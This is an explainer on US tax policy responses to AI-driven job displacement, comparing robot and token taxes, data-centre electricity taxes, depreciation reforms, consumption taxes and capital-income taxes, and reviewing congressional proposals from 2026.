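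Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, including 36 percent from payroll taxes. Their companion chapter, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, proves that as labour's share of income falls toward zero, so does the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of output. For example, a 25 percent tax on labour income raises 14 percent of national income when workers receive 56 percent of it, but 7.5 percent when they receive 30 percent.

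Total revenue might nevertheless hold up, although Bloomberg Government cites a worst case in which job losses cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15 percent. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and Patel, describes a study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI improves the US budget in every scenario. Federal debt in 30 years is lower by 39 to 49 percent of GDP, because faster growth brings in more tax. The payroll-financed programmes could therefore run short while the rest of the budget improves, and Congress could use general revenue to support them.

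### Taxing robots

In an August 2026 essay, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed taxing robots and AI tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. He argued that employers pay payroll tax on workers but can usually write off a robot immediately (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots*). Gates wants the taxes to slow automation slightly and fund retraining and a stronger safety net.

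In the earlier example, a firm saved about $9,500 a year by using a $200,000 machine to replace an average worker who earned about $73,000 in cash pay. If the firm owed payroll tax on the machine as if it were still paying that worker, the employer's half would be about $5,600 a year, and the firm would still buy the machine. It would keep the worker if it owed both halves, because the tax of about $11,200 would exceed the savings.

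When Gates made a similar proposal in 2017, the economist Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that a robot tax would slow growth and could reduce hiring where robots help people work. Gates replies that critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a richer economy can afford some inefficiency to keep people employed. His reply is more persuasive for machines that save little money, since society loses little output when a person does the job instead.

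The tax would also need a definition of a robot. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who heads the American Action Forum, asked Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?" A manufacturer could link ten robotic arms and declare them a single machine. South Korea avoided some of this difficulty by reducing an existing tax credit for automation equipment, because the credit's rules already specified which machines qualified.

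A government could instead tax companies that cut jobs because of automation. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) consider such a tax fairly easy to apply when a call centre replaces its staff with chatbots. It is much harder to apply when a law firm hires fewer junior lawyers, or when a company loses sales and automates in the same year. A new competitor that never employed anyone would owe nothing, which would put established firms at a disadvantage.

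Ramzanali also lists a tax on layoffs. It would avoid the need to define a robot, but companies would also owe it for layoffs in recessions, and they could avoid it by automating jobs as people leave them. Experience-rated unemployment insurance already charges employers more when they lay off workers, though in many states the charge is too small to matter much.

### Taxing tokens

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a token tax in August 2026. The rate would depend on the national unemployment rate, according to Leddy, and the money would pay for jobs in fields such as child care, health care and construction. Linking the tax rate to unemployment would keep it low if AI destroys few jobs. But an ordinary recession would also raise it, at a time when firms have less money to spare.

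AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so a token tax might be easy to collect. But each company defines its own tokens. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different counts on different models, and companies can change how they count. A fixed tax per token would also raise the price of cheaper models by a larger percentage. At $1 per million tokens, it would double the price of a model that costs $1 per million and add 4 percent to the price of one that costs $25.

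A percentage tax on the price would solve both problems, because it would not depend on how a company counts. But it would miss firms that run open-weight models on their own servers, since those firms receive no bill for AI use.

The most important choice in designing a tax on AI use is who pays it. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumers but not businesses. They warn that a tax on business use accumulates along the supply chain. A carmaker would pay it on its own AI use and again, through higher prices, on the AI that its designers and accountants use. Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at the AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a token tax.

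An AI tax that exempted businesses would leave the gap between workers and AI unchanged, because firms would pay no tax on the AI they use in place of staff. During his campaign for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed taxing large companies' use of AI while exempting consumers, which could narrow the gap.

The warning about supply chains also applies to payroll tax, since labour is a business input too. If Congress keeps the payroll tax, taxing AI services at the same rate would at least stop the employer's half from favouring AI. But it would give firms a new reason to use other software or run AI on their own machines.

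Gordon and Patel also point out that a tax high enough to slow the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A single tax is therefore unlikely to give supporters both fewer lost jobs and a large fund for displaced workers.

Taxing electricity avoids the problem of definition, because a kilowatt-hour is the same for every company. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, about a thousandth of what payroll taxes bring in.

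### Slower deductions for machines

Wamhoff and colleagues at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy compare a firm that pays $500,000 over ten years for a machine with one that pays a worker the same amount. The first deducts the machine's price immediately, while the second deducts $50,000 of wages a year. They call this a bias toward machines. To remove it, they suggest that Congress return to the depreciation rules of 2017 or make firms deduct a machine's price only as it wears out. They also want Congress to sharply limit deductions for interest.

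The example is a stronger argument against the interest deduction than against expensing. Suppose the firm borrows at 7 percent and pays the lender $50,000 at the end of each year. About $351,000 of its payments covers the machine's price, and the other $149,000 is interest. Expensing the price saves about $73,700 in corporate tax. Deducting the wages saves $10,500 a year, which is also worth about $73,700 today. The machine's advantage comes from the interest deductions, which are worth about another $23,900, although some lenders pay tax on the interest they receive.

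People on both sides of the argument about expensing see a problem with combining it with interest deductions. Wamhoff and colleagues note that many supporters of expensing consider it a potential tax shelter when firms can also deduct nearly all their interest. Korinek and Lockwood's chapter describes a tax with full expensing and no interest deduction as the way, in theory, to tax only unusually high profits.

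Making firms deduct a machine's price as it wears out would have a larger effect. The $100,000 machine in the earlier example has to earn $22,000 a year with expensing. Under this reform it would have to earn about $23,860, or 8.5 percent more, which is slightly above the 7.65 percent that payroll tax adds to a wage. The reform would roughly close the gap for a firm that buys machines with its own money.

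Ending bonus depreciation would raise the cost of vans, laptops and every other machine that people use in their jobs. Employment grew faster in the counties that gained most from bonus depreciation, so ending it could reduce employment even if some firms replaced fewer workers.

### Data centres

Other proposals would slow deductions only for data centres. Leddy reports that a July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would end their bonus depreciation, while Wamhoff and colleagues describe the bill as tying the fastest deductions to environmental and energy standards. Senator Ron Wyden's plan would end bonus depreciation and other tax breaks for data centres and tax their operators' gross receipts. He proposed it in August and again in October, alongside proposals to help displaced workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*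 (2026).

Without the bonus, a data centre's servers would cost about 2.9 percent more to use. If equipment makes up half of an AI provider's costs and the provider passes the whole increase on to customers, a $60,000 AI bill would rise by about $870. The employer's payroll tax on a $60,000 salary is $4,590, so ending the bonus would offset less than a fifth of that tax.

The Tax Foundation objects that investors could build data centres abroad, where the proposals would not apply, and US customers could buy the same AI services from there. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute shares this concern, but he expects demand to be strong enough for companies to build data centres in the United States without subsidies. If he is right, ending the tax break would raise revenue without moving much investment or protecting many jobs.

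### Taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting the main burden of tax from labour to consumption as AI displaces workers. A consumption tax applies to people's spending whether their money came from working or from owning machines, and it does not discourage investment. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate *k* has the same effect as taxing wages and existing wealth at *k*/(1 + *k*). A 25 percent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth.

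A tax of about 9 percent on everything US consumers buy could replace the $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes, since they spend more than $20 trillion a year. Workers would still pay, but the tax on work would fall from about 14 percent of labour cost to 8 percent because people who live on wealth would pay too. Exempting food or housing would require a higher rate on other purchases.

A tax on spending would take a larger share of income from poorer households, because they spend more of what they receive. Retired people who paid payroll tax all their working lives would also have to pay it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each household on its income minus its savings, at rates that rise with spending, and using some of the revenue to support people with low incomes. They would tax robots and computing power directly only if AI systems eventually consumed much of the economy's output themselves.

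In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu of the Tax Foundation also prefers consumption taxes to special taxes on AI. Holtz-Eakin sees no need for new kinds of tax, because income and consumption will still exist and governments know how to tax them.

### Taxing capital income

Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, would instead tax investment income more heavily, since owners of capital are likely to receive much of the gain from AI. Congress could raise rates on corporate profits and capital gains, or tax gains that escape income tax when the owner dies. In the study they describe, debt would fall below its current share of GDP if the government taxed the gains at ordinary income tax rates.

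The Cato Institute (2026) disputes the premise that the United States taxes capital too lightly compared with labour. Holtz-Eakin doubts that Congress would ever raise the tax on capital gains.

These taxes would raise money from successful AI companies but might not make firms automate less. A higher corporate rate does little to discourage firms from buying machines as long as they can expense them. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to place half the stock of the largest AI companies in a public fund would also leave the tax on using AI unchanged. The taxes and the fund could both pay for benefits that payroll taxes no longer cover.

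### Legislation by December 2026

None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes his September bill, which would make the companies that profit most from AI contribute to a trust fund for workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Wyden's October bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
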